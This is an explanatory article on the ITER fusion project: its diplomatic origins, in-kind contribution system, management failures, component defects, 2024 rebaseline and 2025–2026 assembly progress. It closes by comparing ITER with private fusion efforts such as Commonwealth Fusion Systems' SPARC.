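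Webb had more than 300 parts whose failure could have ended the mission, many of them in the sunshield. The sunshield and mirror unfolded in January 2022. A small meteoroid damaged one of the mirror's 18 segments that May, but the telescope still produced sharper images than its designers had required. NASA and its partners released the first full set of images in July. By the end of the year, astronomers had used Webb to detect carbon dioxide in the atmosphere of a planet around another star and to confirm that some galaxies existed less than 400 million years after the Big Bang.

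## ITER from the 1985 summit to the 2016 schedule

ITER has no lead agency that can overrule its partners, as NASA could on the Webb telescope. Seven members agreed in 2006 to build it and planned to switch it on in 2016. In 2016, they moved the date to the end of 2025.

### What ITER is for

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot gas, called a plasma, in place so that atomic nuclei can fuse. Its fuel will be deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and release a neutron.

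The ITER Organization's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* gives the goal as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. Physicists call the ratio of fusion power to heating power Q, so ITER's target is a Q of 10. About a fifth of the fusion energy goes to the helium nuclei that fusion produces, which stay in the plasma and keep it hot. At a Q of 10 they would supply about 100 megawatts, twice the external heating. No tokamak had achieved this when the members signed the agreement.

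A Q of 10 does not mean that ITER would produce ten times as much electricity as it used. The 500 megawatts is heat, and ITER has no turbines to turn it into electricity. A power station that converted 35% of it would get 175 megawatts. The 50 megawatts, meanwhile, counts only the heat that reaches the plasma. If the heating equipment were 40% efficient, it would draw 125 megawatts from the grid. That would leave 50 megawatts for the magnets, refrigerators and pumps, which could easily use it all. (Both efficiencies are only illustrations.)

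### From a summit to three design offices

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. Their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985) ends with a paragraph that calls for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" on fusion but does not mention a machine, a budget or a date.

*The ways and means of ITER* (Åberg 2021) explains why fusion suited the 1985 summit. The main nuclear powers had declassified their fusion research in the 1950s, so the scientists already knew one another. Fusion was prestigious, but any commercial use was so distant that sharing the research carried little short-term risk. Evgenii Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, lobbied for it. *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* (McCray 2014) describes ITER as a product of both.

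Fusion scientists were less enthusiastic. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community each had plans for their own next tokamak, and many Europeans distrusted a project that the superpowers had started for political reasons. But none of them could afford such a machine alone. The four began joint design work in 1988.

A year later, a working group considered how to divide the detailed design work. The Europeans had built JET, a large tokamak in England, with a central team that awarded contracts by open competition, and they thought this more efficient. Other partners wanted to send less money across borders. The group proposed a compromise in which the director would propose packages of work, the council would allocate them, and each partner would carry out its own. It also created a currency, the ITER unit of account, to compare contributions from partners with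 very different wages. ITER's in-kind system therefore dates from a compromise over design work, reached long before construction began.

The partners also had to decide where the designers would work. Germany, Japan and the United States each offered a site, and none would withdraw. A task force concluded that a single site would be best and listed twice as many disadvantages as advantages for using several. The negotiators still chose all three, in Garching, Naka and San Diego, and gave the council a formal seat in Moscow.

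The first director, Paul-Henri Rebut, clashed with the council and left in 1994. He later said the search for compromise had often overridden the project's real needs. Robert Aymar, who later headed CERN, succeeded him. According to Åberg, the machine grew in these years because the designers tried to satisfy every partner.

### The American withdrawal

By 1998 the four partners had finished the design of a reactor that would cost about $10 billion to build. Under their agreement, the collaboration would end that July unless all four signed an extension. Physics World's *American hesitation puts ITER in limbo* (1998) reported that the US Department of Energy wanted to sign but Congress would not agree. The council improvised an arrangement to continue the work and told the designers to look for cheaper options.

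That autumn the United States agreed to one more year but began recalling its scientists. A physicist at Garching told Times Higher Education's *Eye witness* (1998) that this was in effect notice of withdrawal, and that the San Diego office would close and about 60 jobs would be lost.

AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) attributes the American withdrawal to concerns about cost and management. Åberg thinks domestic finances and politics decided it. *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American spending on fusion had fallen from about $600 million a year in the late 1970s, in 1995 prices, to $232 million. ITER would have taken up much of what was left. Europhysics News contrasted the United States, where oil was cheap and Congress saw no urgency, with Japan, which had little energy of its own.

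The other partners were in trouble too. Japan, in a financial crisis, asked to postpone construction by three years, and Russia could not pay its share. They could continue the project because designing the reactor was cheap compared with building it.

In 2001 the ITER partners finished a smaller design that would cost roughly 5 billion euros, about half as much as the previous one. To save money, they gave up on ignition, the point at which a plasma keeps burning with no external heating. They aimed instead for a Q of 10, meaning fusion power ten times the heating power supplied to the plasma.

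The new estimate was too low. Rem Haange, a senior ITER official, told Physics Today (*Cost increases at fusion project going critical*, 2013) that the planners had largely produced it by halving the price of the rejected machine, although costs do not fall in proportion to size. They had also used Canadian wages, which were low at the time, because Canada was bidding to host the reactor. A 2002 Department of Energy review had nonetheless found the estimate well supported and the design unusually mature.

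### Cadarache or Rokkasho

The United States rejoined in 2003, and China and South Korea joined the same year. The choice of site came down to Cadarache, a nuclear research centre in the south of France, and Rokkasho in northern Japan. The members could not agree, and the project stalled for 18 months.

The ITER parties settled on Cadarache in June 2005, after Europe offered Japan compensation. Japan could name the first director-general and would get more staff posts and contracts than its contribution would normally have earned. Europe also agreed to help pay for a separate fusion programme in Japan, the Broader Approach, which included a research centre at Rokkasho. When the first director-general left in 2010, the members let Japan choose the second as well.

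Europe had already made a similar bargain among its own members. Spain had offered a site at Vandellòs, and when the European Union chose Cadarache instead, it put the agency responsible for Europe's contribution in Barcelona. Bernard Bigot, who later led ITER, told Åberg that the arrangement was probably wrong technically but was the only way to keep the project moving.

India joined before the members signed the agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. It took effect in October 2007.

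### Credits instead of prices

Europe covers about 45% of ITER's construction cost, and each of the other six members covers about 9%. Åberg puts the share of contributions made in kind at 85% to 90%, which is unusually high even for big science.

When a component arrives and passes inspection, the central organisation credits the member with a fixed number of units of account, whatever the part cost to make. Members do not have to tell ITER what they spent. Physics Today reported that China or India might pay a half or a third as much as the United States or a European country for the same item and would receive the same credit.

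The central organisation designed the machine, set the technical standards and would assemble the parts, but it could not give orders to the domestic agencies, which answered to their own governments. Science (2014) reported that when an agency disagreed with the central managers, it sometimes went behind their backs and put pressure on them through its country's delegates to the ITER council.

### A cable made in Japan for an American magnet

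ITER's members had joined partly so that their industries could learn to build fusion reactors. They all wanted a share of the advanced parts, so they divided the work on difficult components instead of giving each one to a single manufacturer. Six of the seven made niobium-tin superconducting wire for the magnets. Richard Hawryluk, a former deputy head of ITER, told *Physics Today* that the members knew this was inefficient and chose to do it at their own expense. ITER's engineers called the result the "conductor zoo", according to Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* article *A Star in a Bottle* (2014).

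One example of how the system worked is the central solenoid, a magnet about 12 metres tall in the middle of the ring that drives an electric current through the plasma. The United States was responsible for building it and hired General Atomics to wind its six coils in San Diego. Japan, which had worked on the prototype, campaigned to supply the cable.

In 2010 two Japanese companies sent samples of cable for ITER's solenoid to a test centre in Switzerland. The solenoid had to survive 60,000 pulses, but the cable was deteriorating after 6,000. American officials then asked for a sample from a New Jersey supplier that already made similar wire for other ITER magnets. The sample performed well in 2012, and the officials urged Japan to buy from the supplier. Japan refused to spend that much of its contribution in the United States, and ITER's managers could not force it to.

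The engineers tried twisting the Japanese cable more tightly, and after more than two years of discussion and trials, the tighter twist worked. Osamu Motojima, the Japanese physicist who was then director-general, denied that the manufacturers had ever failed. When Khatchadourian visited the San Diego workshop, it was still mostly empty.

Any buyer might have lost some of this time, because the alloy is brittle and nobody had used it in such a demanding magnet. But a single buyer could have switched to the New Jersey supplier in 2012. In return for the delay, Japan got the expertise it had wanted from ITER.

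The members also divided the work of making the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma. In 2014 they planned to make two of its nine segments in South Korea and seven in Europe. The vessel is the first barrier against a release of radioactivity, and Akko Maas, an ITER official, told Åberg that any engineer would advise having one company make all of it. The design called for some features to be welded, but the Europeans decided to bolt them, which was cheaper. Bigot wrote in *Pull together for fusion* that by 2015 it was too late and too expensive to change how the vessel was made.

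### The Madia assessment

ITER's agreement requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. According to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), a firm headed by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, carried out the third assessment. Madia worked on it with Charles Shank, a retired Berkeley professor, and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy secretary of energy.

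They delivered it in October 2013, and its summary warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The council let only a few senior people read the full report, but *The New Yorker* published the summary. The main findings were:

- The central organisation and the domestic agencies worked largely independently and did not see that each depended on the other's success.
- The council acted only when it was unanimous, and politics often swayed its votes. Science reported that this had had a "devastating effect" on cost and schedule.
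- ITER had too many senior managers, partly because the nationalities of its staff had to reflect what each member paid.
- ITER had no realistic schedule.

Madia's team made 11 recommendations, including replacing Motojima sooner than planned, cutting the number of senior managers, producing a believable schedule, and strengthening nuclear safety and systems engineering (making sure all the parts work together). The team also told the council to act like a board of directors.

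Motojima accepted the recommendations, but he was not responsible for all of these problems. Khatchadourian describes Motojima's attempts to centralise the project. The agencies would not give up control until they trusted the central organisation, which could not become more effective without that control. Motojima also said that nationality had sometimes prevented him from appointing the best person to a post. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the council, replied that Motojima could have done so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure (*Turmoil at ITER continues*, Physics Today, 2014).

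All three assessors were American, and the United States was the most discontented member, so the other members might have suspected bias. But an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. Consultants working for the European Parliament were also harsh about Europe's own agency, calling its decision-making "cumbersome" (quoted in Research Professional News, *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report*, 2013).

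Iotti said the council took the criticism more seriously this time. It also had a financial reason to do so, because Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the American share, had made about 12% of that year's money conditional on ITER carrying out the recommendations.

### Bigot's reforms

Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, replaced Motojima in March 2015. According to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015), the council let him make any technical decision he thought was in the project's interest and appoint almost all senior staff on merit. The council also created an executive project board, where he and the heads of the seven agencies could settle disputes directly.

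Bigot also got a reserve fund worth several percent of the cost of the components. Before this, a member had good reason to resist any design change that made its part more expensive, and the argument could last months. With the fund, Bigot could compensate that member's agency and proceed with the change.

These reforms did not change the agreement, since any change would have required all seven members to ratify it again. The agencies kept their contracts, and an agency head who disagreed with Bigot could still appeal to the council. Bigot thought managing the members was harder than the engineering. In his view, CERN had an easier task because its members were all European and followed the same standards.

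### The 2016 baseline

Bigot's team then prepared a new baseline, and the council asked 14 experts under Albrecht Wagner, the former head of a German accelerator laboratory, to check it. Kramer (2016), in *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*, reports that the experts praised Bigot's leadership and saw substantial improvement over the previous year, but found that trust between the central organisation and the agencies was "still not deep". The design was 89% complete, and the members had built 24% of the components.

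The experts confirmed that the central organisation would need another 4.6 billion euros to reach first plasma, the first test with hot gas in the machine. They gave December 2025 as the earliest possible date, and warned that neither the cost nor the date was reliable yet because neither included any contingency.

ITER could meet even that date only by postponing work on parts it would need later. First plasma would be a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, followed by years of further assembly. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the baseline the council agreed in 2016 put deuterium-tritium operation, which ITER's main goal requires, in 2035.

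This schedule left only about two years for the main experiments, which would use deuterium-tritium fuel, before shutdown began in 2037. The agreement lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and sets aside the last five for shutting the machine down, unless France accepts a shorter period. The council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but all seven members must agree at least six years before it ends. They would have had to decide by October 2036, soon after the main experiments began.

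American support was also uncertain. The agreement did not allow the United States to withdraw before October 2017, but Congress could still refuse to pay. Senators tried to remove ITER's funding from three spending bills, and the House restored it each time. In May 2016 the Department of Energy advised staying in the project for the time being, according to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016). By 2018 the United States owed $65 million in cash contributions.

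### Why ITER has no single price

In April 2018 Paul Dabbar, a senior official at the US Department of Energy, told a Senate subcommittee that ITER would cost $65 billion to build. Bigot maintained that it would cost $22 billion. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018) explains where the figures came from.

The members do not report what they spend on components, so anyone who wants a total has to scale up one member's costs. The Department of Energy started with the highest estimate of the American contribution, 6.4 billion dollars. Dividing that by the American share of about 9% gives roughly 70 billion dollars, close to Dabbar's figure.

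The same calculation with European costs gives a much lower total. Europe expected to pay 11.7 billion euros between 2007 and 2035, which implies about 25.6 billion euros for the whole project, or about 32 billion dollars at the exchange rate of the time.

More than half of the gap between the American estimate of 65 billion dollars and the European estimate of 32 billion comes from contingency. The American estimate included almost 50% for unforeseen problems and the European one 10%. Without these allowances, the estimates fall to about 43 billion and 29 billion. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from higher American prices. The Department of Energy also widened the gap by choosing its highest estimate. Its 2016 report to Congress had put the cost to the United States at 4.6 to 4.8 billion dollars up to 2035, which would imply a total of a little over 50 billion for the whole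 project.

Europe's costs are a better basis than America's for estimating the total because Europe is paying for almost half of the project. An error of 100 million dollars in the European figure changes the estimated total by about 220 million, compared with 1.1 billion for the same error in the American figure. Europe isn't entirely typical either, since it also has to construct the buildings.

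ITER's 22 billion dollars looks too low as well. Bigot argued that China, India, South Korea and Russia, which together supply 36% of the project, pay 15% to 20% less than Europe, but that would reduce the European-based total by only 5% to 7%. The figure may also have covered less of the project. In 2016 ITER told Congress in a draft paper that reaching first plasma would cost 18 to 22 billion euros, and the members would then have had another ten years of work to pay for.

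### What caused the delays and overruns

ITER's novelty explains some of its trouble. Steven Cowley, who ran Britain's fusion laboratory, pointed out in 2013 that new nuclear power stations in Europe were costing two to two and a half times their budgets, about as far over as ITER, even though their technology was well known. This is a fair defence of ITER, but it also suggests novelty was not the only cause.

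The original estimate was clearly unrealistic. In 2005, before the members had signed the agreement, the United States recalculated its own share, which rose from 513 million dollars to 924 million in 2002 prices (Fusion Power Associates, *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER*, 2005). Of the increase, 132 million was contingency, 101 million was for running an American project office, and the rest came from a new estimate based partly on industry prices. ITER's managers could not have caused this increase, because the organisation did not exist yet.

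Design changes added to the cost because ITER started building before the design was ready. The reactor building has to contain radioactivity, so workers can't drill into the finished walls in many places. Engineers had to decide in advance where to put more than 80,000 steel plates to support equipment that others were still designing. Stefano Chiocchio, who was in charge of making the parts fit together, guessed that each day of delay to the building cost close to a million euros.

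Divided authority made such problems slower to solve. To save money, the European agency wanted to halve the planned thickness of the concrete slab under the reactor. The French regulator judged this unsafe, so ITER's engineers designed an extra structure to spread the weight. Chiocchio spent six months finding room for it. The resulting delay affected all seven members, although the savings would have gone to Europe.

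*Nature*'s 2014 editorial *Iterative processes* blamed ITER's problems on leadership and project management, not physics or engineering. This understates the technical difficulty, since the solenoid cable was hard to make, but poor planning and divided authority made the technical problems worse. An impossible schedule led ITER to start building too early, which forced more changes, and each change could start a dispute that nobody had the authority to settle. Bigot's reforms addressed this lack of authority, but the 2016 baseline still had no allowance for problems, and ITER later abandoned its 2025 date after the pandemic and the discovery of faulty components.

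## ITER's defects, new schedule and assembly, 2017 to 2026

By October 2020, ITER had told its members and the public that it could not produce a first plasma in 2025 as planned, according to its *Press Conference Summary* (2024). The pandemic had closed some of its suppliers' factories, left others short of workers, delayed shipping and made components harder to inspect. ITER also admitted that some of its planning had been too optimistic; the 2016 schedule had no contingency.

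Worse problems followed when the French nuclear regulator halted assembly in 2021 and engineers found leaks in cooling pipes in 2022. ITER had given up on its 2025 target before these problems, but both added to the delay.

### Sectors that did not fit together

Engineers assemble the core of the reactor from nine modules, each a 40-degree wedge of the ring weighing about 1,100 tonnes. Each module contains one sector of the vacuum vessel, two large magnet coils and a set of thermal shield panels. The first problem was with the vessel sectors, which are more than 14 metres tall and which engineers have to weld together into a sealed chamber.

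In 2016 South Korea, which was already due to make two sectors, took over two of Europe's seven, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Manufacturers build each sector from four segments, using more than 1.6 km of welds. As a weld cools, it shrinks and pulls the surrounding steel out of shape. The main cause of the defect, according to Barabaschi's *The ITER Project* (2025), was that the manufacturers cut the segments' edges to their final shape before welding the segments together, and the welding then distorted the edges.

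The trade journal NEI Magazine reports that some edges of ITER's vacuum vessel sectors were out of line by up to two centimetres, but they had to match to within millimetres. ITER could not weld the affected sectors together as planned.

Splitting the vessel between two manufacturers does not fully explain this defect. Korean and European sectors both needed repairs, and a single manufacturer could also have cut the edges too early. But it might have noticed the mistake on its first sector and avoided it on the other eight. Europe's later sectors still benefited from Korea's experience, according to the head of Europe's ITER agency.

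### The regulator's hold and the leaking pipes

The regulator stopped assembly at a hold point, a stage of construction that a nuclear operator cannot pass without permission. Barabaschi's presentation links the halt to the distorted sectors. Concerns about radiation on the site also contributed, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024).

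ITER nevertheless lowered its first module, number 6, into the pit in May 2022. This was presumably possible because a crane can lift a module back out, whereas welds between sectors are very hard to undo.

The leaks were in the thermal shield, a set of cold panels that keep heat away from the magnets, which must operate at about minus 269 °C. Helium flowing through pipes on the panels cools the shield. Manufacturing had left traces of chlorine on the pipes, and bending and welding had left the metal under stress. Together these caused stress corrosion, in which chemical attack slowly cracks stressed metal.

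Module 6 had taken 18 months to assemble, according to NEI Magazine's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*. ITER took it out of the pit in July 2023, 14 months after installing it, and dismantled it for repair.

To repair the sectors, welders added metal to the distorted edges and checked it with ultrasound and X-rays. They then bolted portable milling machines to each sector and cut the edges back to the right shape. For the thermal shield, workers replaced about 23 km of pipe and shaved two millimetres off the panels in case corrosion had spread. They polished the panels instead of coating them with silver again, because a very smooth surface gives off little heat. ITER had two of the nine sets of panels made new.

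The pandemic may have helped some defects go unnoticed, since inspectors could not always visit factories. But it did not cause manufacturers to cut the edges too early, and ITER acknowledged problems in design, manufacturing and "project culture".

### Nine years late, or four

Since the machine was already in pieces, ITER reconsidered the order of the work. Under the plan that Barabaschi presented in June 2024, ITER will not switch the machine on until it has installed many of the parts that the 2016 plan had left until after first plasma.

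| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma, a brief test | 2025 | dropped |
| Start of research operation | none | 2034 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay cited in news reports is the gap between two very different milestones, the first plasma planned for 2025 and the research operation planned for 2034. The first plasma would have been a short test in hydrogen with a current of 100,000 amperes. Research operation will last 27 months and build up to 15 million amperes, 150 times as much. Barabaschi called the first-plasma milestone "symbolic", although ITER had used it as its main target for years.

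The four-year figure compares when each plan expects deuterium-tritium operation, which ITER needs to reach its goal of a Q of 10, so it is the better measure of how much later ITER expects to achieve what it was built for. It is also the more optimistic of the two figures, because the 2024 plan allows only five years between switching the machine on and using deuterium-tritium fuel, while the 2016 plan allowed about ten. ITER reasonably argues that it will need less time because it will have less left to install after 2034, but nobody will be able to check this until then.

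The new dates do not fit the members' agreement. Unless the members extend it, ITER will have to begin closing in 2037, two years before deuterium-tritium operation. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, says the project's end has moved from 2042 to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. The agreement can be extended only until 2052, so running until 2059 would apparently require all seven members to amend it. The members must also agree on any extension by 2036, before ITER is due to have any results with deuterium-tritium fuel.

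### Tungsten instead of beryllium

The 2024 plan also changes the first wall, the surface that faces the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. Atoms that come off the wall can enter the plasma and cool it. Beryllium atoms are very light and cool it only slightly, but tungsten atoms are much heavier and radiate away far more of its heat, which could make a Q of 10 harder to reach.

ITER accepted that risk mainly because a power station would probably not use beryllium. "You will not find a fusion reactor project that plans to use beryllium," Barabaschi told reporters, according to the ITER Organization. Experiments with a tungsten wall should therefore be more useful to the designers of later machines. Beryllium dust is also toxic, and Europe's ITER agency told the auditors that tungsten would make it easier to show that the reactor is safe. Asked whether the change was risky, Barabaschi replied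 that no wall material was easy, and that results from other tokamaks made him confident of reaching a Q of 10 with tungsten.

ITER will begin operating with a temporary wall, where damage is acceptable, to protect the vessel and the shielding behind it while operators learn to control the plasma. It is also adding heating equipment to test the wall under realistic heat before using tritium, and will cool some of the magnet coils to their operating temperature before installing them. These precautions take time, but a faulty coil would be much harder to replace once it was inside the machine.

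### What the members have agreed to pay

Barabaschi put the extra cost of the plan at 5 billion euros. This covers the central organisation's costs but not what the members spend on their own components, and ITER's account of the announcement doesn't specify which year's prices the figure uses. If the members divided the 5 billion as they divide construction costs, Europe would pay about 2.3 billion euros and each of the others about 450 million.

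The European Court of Auditors estimated that the plan would cost Europe an extra 4.2 billion euros. This figure probably includes Europe's share of the 5 billion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice. Inflation explains only a small part of the extra cost. In its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), Fusion for Energy, Europe's ITER agency, attributes 224 million euros, in 2008 prices, to inflation caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

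As of its June 2026 meeting, the ITER Council had not announced formal adoption of the whole plan or its cost. It received the proposal in June 2024 and sent it for further evaluation (ITER, 2024). That November it "endorsed the overall approach" but asked for lower costs and for the project to be divided into phases (ITER, 2024). The only money it approved was the 2025 budget. ITER's *Support for baseline approach* (2024) describes the new baseline as a working plan for monitoring progress and managing the work.

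In June 2025 the council reviewed the phased version, and ITER (2025) said it would continue with Phase 1, which lasts until the end of 2028. A year later ITER (2026) reported that the council was pleased with progress "under Baseline 2024", again without mentioning a decision on the full cost.

Managers use ITER's 2024 plan as the baseline for measuring progress, but the members have not clearly committed to all of it. This may suit them, because any member could block a vote on the full 5 billion euros, while proceeding in phases lets work continue as governments put off the argument about money.

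Europe cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021 to 2027 by about 1.05 billion euros, or 19%, and the figures for 2028 onwards depend on negotiations over the next EU budget. The auditors warned that Europe might not be able to keep paying its higher contribution.

### Seven modules in the pit

Assembly has gone well since the repairs. ITER reorganised the work and replaced the assembly contracts in 2023, then lowered module 7 into the pit on 10 April 2025, three weeks ahead of schedule. The repaired module 6 followed in June. In November 2025 ITER installed module 5, the first with a European sector (ITER, *Sector module installation*).

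According to ITER's *Vacuum vessel assembly*, ITER planned four more installations for 2026, and it completed all four. Some of the improvement came from practice. For the April 2025 lift, managers brought back people who had handled module 6 in 2022 and 2023 but had since moved to other jobs on the site. Managers wanted them because they understood the reasons for the procedures and could judge when to depart from them.

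The seventh installation, on 25 and 26 November 2026, was the hardest so far because the crew had to lower the module between two others. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they lowered it 14 cm further from the centre than its final position, because the wedge-shaped gap widens away from the centre. Even so, they had less than 5 cm to spare on each side, and they paused regularly to let the load stop swaying. The descent took four hours and the whole operation about 24.

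ITER expects to install the two remaining modules, 2 and 3, by the second quarter of 2027. Under the 2024 plan the final module was due in December 2027, according to ITER (2026), so ITER is about six months ahead. All the vessel sectors are on site, since Europe delivered the last one by early October 2026. In November 2025 ITER also said it was spending slightly less than planned, but that comparison probably leaves out much of what the members spend on components.

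Being six months ahead of the 2024 plan is an achievement, because module assembly is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project can finish. But ITER wrote that plan after it knew about the defects and had begun repairing them, so the plan was easier to meet than the 2016 one. Some work also remains late. Fusion for Energy had completed 91% of the milestones due by the end of 2025, its best annual result.

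### What remains before 2034

ITER's next major task is to align the nine sectors and weld them into one vessel. Hochwarth (2026), in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, reports that twelve robots will do the welding and must avoid distorting the ring. Welding distortion caused the original defect, and a mistake would be much harder to repair this time because the sectors will be in the pit with magnets around them. The speed at which ITER lowered the modules is weak evidence of how the welding will go. Neither ITER nor the trade press gave a date for the welding when they reported the seventh installation.

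Workers must then install the shield blocks, the temporary wall and the divertor, which absorbs intense heat at the bottom of the vessel. They also have to finish the heating equipment and the system that protects the machine when the plasma suddenly becomes unstable. Engineers will then commission the machine, testing its systems together before making a plasma. The Webb telescope's managers found many of their problems at a similar stage. ITER has allowed more time for commissioning than it did in 2016, but six months is a small margin for more than seven years of work of a kind nobody has done at this scale.

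Relations with the regulator have improved. In 2026 the regulator agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money. The vessel remains subject to nuclear safety rules. ITER needs further approvals as it moves towards operation, and the members still have to agree on what happens after Phase 1 ends in 2028.

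## Whether private companies and China are overtaking ITER

While ITER was repairing its modules, private companies and the Chinese government were building fusion machines that they expect to run years before ITER does. Whether they are overtaking ITER depends on which milestone is used to compare them.

| Milestone | ITER's target | What a rival would have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Q above 1 | 2039 or later | Produce more fusion power than the heating power put into the plasma |
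| Q near 10 | 2039 or later | Produce about ten times the heating power |
| Long burning pulse | 400 seconds, 2039 or later | Run for several minutes with a plasma that mostly heats itself |
| Electricity | none | Send more electricity to the grid than the plant uses |

Physicists call a plasma "burning" when the helium nuclei from fusion heat it more than the external equipment does. Since these nuclei carry only a fifth of the fusion energy, a burning plasma requires a Q above 5.

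Laser fusion has already passed a Q of 1. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. According to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), it is still the only machine to have done so. But its lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, so it was far from producing net electricity.

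No tokamak has reached any of the four milestones. JET, the European machine in England, came closest, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.67. In October 2023 it released a record 69 megajoules in a six-second pulse, according to *Hamiltonian Particle Dynamics in Fusion Plasmas* (2026).

ITER has no turbines, so electricity is an odd test of it, but investors and governments ultimately want electricity. Generating it is also much harder than reaching a Q of 10. The design in *Flat-top plasma operational space of the STEP power plant* (2024), for a British government project, has a Q of about 11 and at least 1,500 megawatts of fusion power. Its designers promise only that more than 100 megawatts of electricity would reach the grid.

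### Why stronger magnets matter

ITER's magnets use niobium alloys, which stop superconducting in very strong magnetic fields. Manufacturers can now make long lengths of high-temperature superconducting tape, a metal ribbon with a thin ceramic layer. This tape carries large currents in fields nearly twice as strong.

A stronger field can hold a plasma at higher pressure. If the plasma's pressure is too high compared with the field's, the plasma becomes unstable, so designers treat the ratio between the two as roughly fixed. The field's pressure rises with the square of its strength. At a given temperature, fusion power rises with the square of the plasma's pressure, because doubling the density doubles both the number of nuclei and how often each one meets another. Together these give:

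fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (pressure ratio)² × (field strength)⁴

ITER's magnetic field is 5.3 tesla at the centre of the plasma. SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building near Boston, will have a field of up to 12.2 tesla, 2.3 times as strong. At the same ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, SPARC's plasma could have 5.3 times the pressure of ITER's and produce 28 times as much fusion power per cubic metre.

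SPARC's designers do not plan to use all of that advantage. They expect up to 140 megawatts from about 20 cubic metres of plasma, while ITER expects 500 megawatts from about 830. SPARC would produce about 12 times as much power per cubic metre, rather than 28, mainly because its designers chose a lower pressure ratio to stay further from instability. It can still aim for the same Q as ITER with about a fortieth of the plasma volume.

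The advantage could also apply to power stations. *Steady State versus Pulsed Tokamak Reactors* (2020) modelled a continuously running tokamak and found that a high magnetic field led to the best design, provided engineers could develop magnets from the new tape.

Strong fields have drawbacks too. The force on the magnets rises with the square of the field, so going from 5.3 to 12.2 tesla makes it about five times as large. A small machine also has less room for the steel that resists this force. Heat leaving the plasma lands on a narrow strip of the wall, and the strip gets narrower as the field gets stronger.

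Neutrons are a bigger problem for a power station than for a prototype. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) calculates that they carry 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion out of the plasma. They damage the surrounding magnets and structure, and a compact machine has less space for shielding. SPARC will run in bursts of about ten seconds, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. It will therefore largely avoid the damage that a power station would have to withstand for years.

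### SPARC

CFS, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spun out in 2018, has raised $4 billion. The company says this is about 30% of all the money the fusion industry has raised (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

CFS started with the magnets because physicists who reviewed the early design doubted them most. In 2021 it tested a large prototype, which helped it raise 1.8 billion dollars, and in 2024 it tested a different type of magnet for driving the plasma current. By August 2026 it had tested 13 of the 18 large D-shaped magnets SPARC needs, and an engineer at the company told Shankland that they all performed almost identically. These tests are the best evidence that any private fusion company has solved a major engineering problem, although the magnets have not yet worked together around a plasma.

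SPARC's schedule has slipped by at least two years. In 2021 CFS expected to pass a Q of 1 in 2025. By August 2025 it was aiming for 2027, and SPARC was about 65% complete, according to ENR, a construction magazine. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of the year and make its first plasma in 2027. That summer CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was roughly 80% complete and that he expected construction to end in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base.

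SPARC thus advanced about 15 percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would be finished in autumn 2027, but the percentages are only a rough guide. When CFS published *Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done*, only two of the 18 magnets were in the hall where the tokamak stands. Much of the assembly was therefore still to come, and that is the stage at which ITER and Webb ran into unexpected problems.

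If SPARC works, it will probably be the first tokamak to exceed a Q of 1. Its designers left a large margin. In their 2020 design paper, Alexander Creely and colleagues predicted a Q of about 11 if the plasma held its heat as well as they expected, and more than 2 if it did so 30% less well. A Q near 10 is much less certain, since a fairly modest shortfall in how well the plasma holds its heat would eliminate most of the predicted gain.

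CFS could settle both questions with a few successful pulses, if it publishes the heating power and the neutron measurements that show how much fusion took place. It would then have reached a Q of 10 at least a decade before ITER. But a ten-second pulse is too short to show whether a machine can sustain a burning plasma for minutes while its walls heat up and erode, so SPARC will not overtake ITER on long pulses.

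SPARC will not generate electricity either. CFS plans to do that with ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia, in the early 2030s. In June the company announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026), and in September it announced its largest order yet of superconducting tape, from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The papers let outsiders check the company's reasoning, but they contain predictions rather than results. CFS has not raised all the money for ARC, and it still needs permits. The early 2030s date also leaves CFS little time to learn from SPARC before building ARC.

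### Helion

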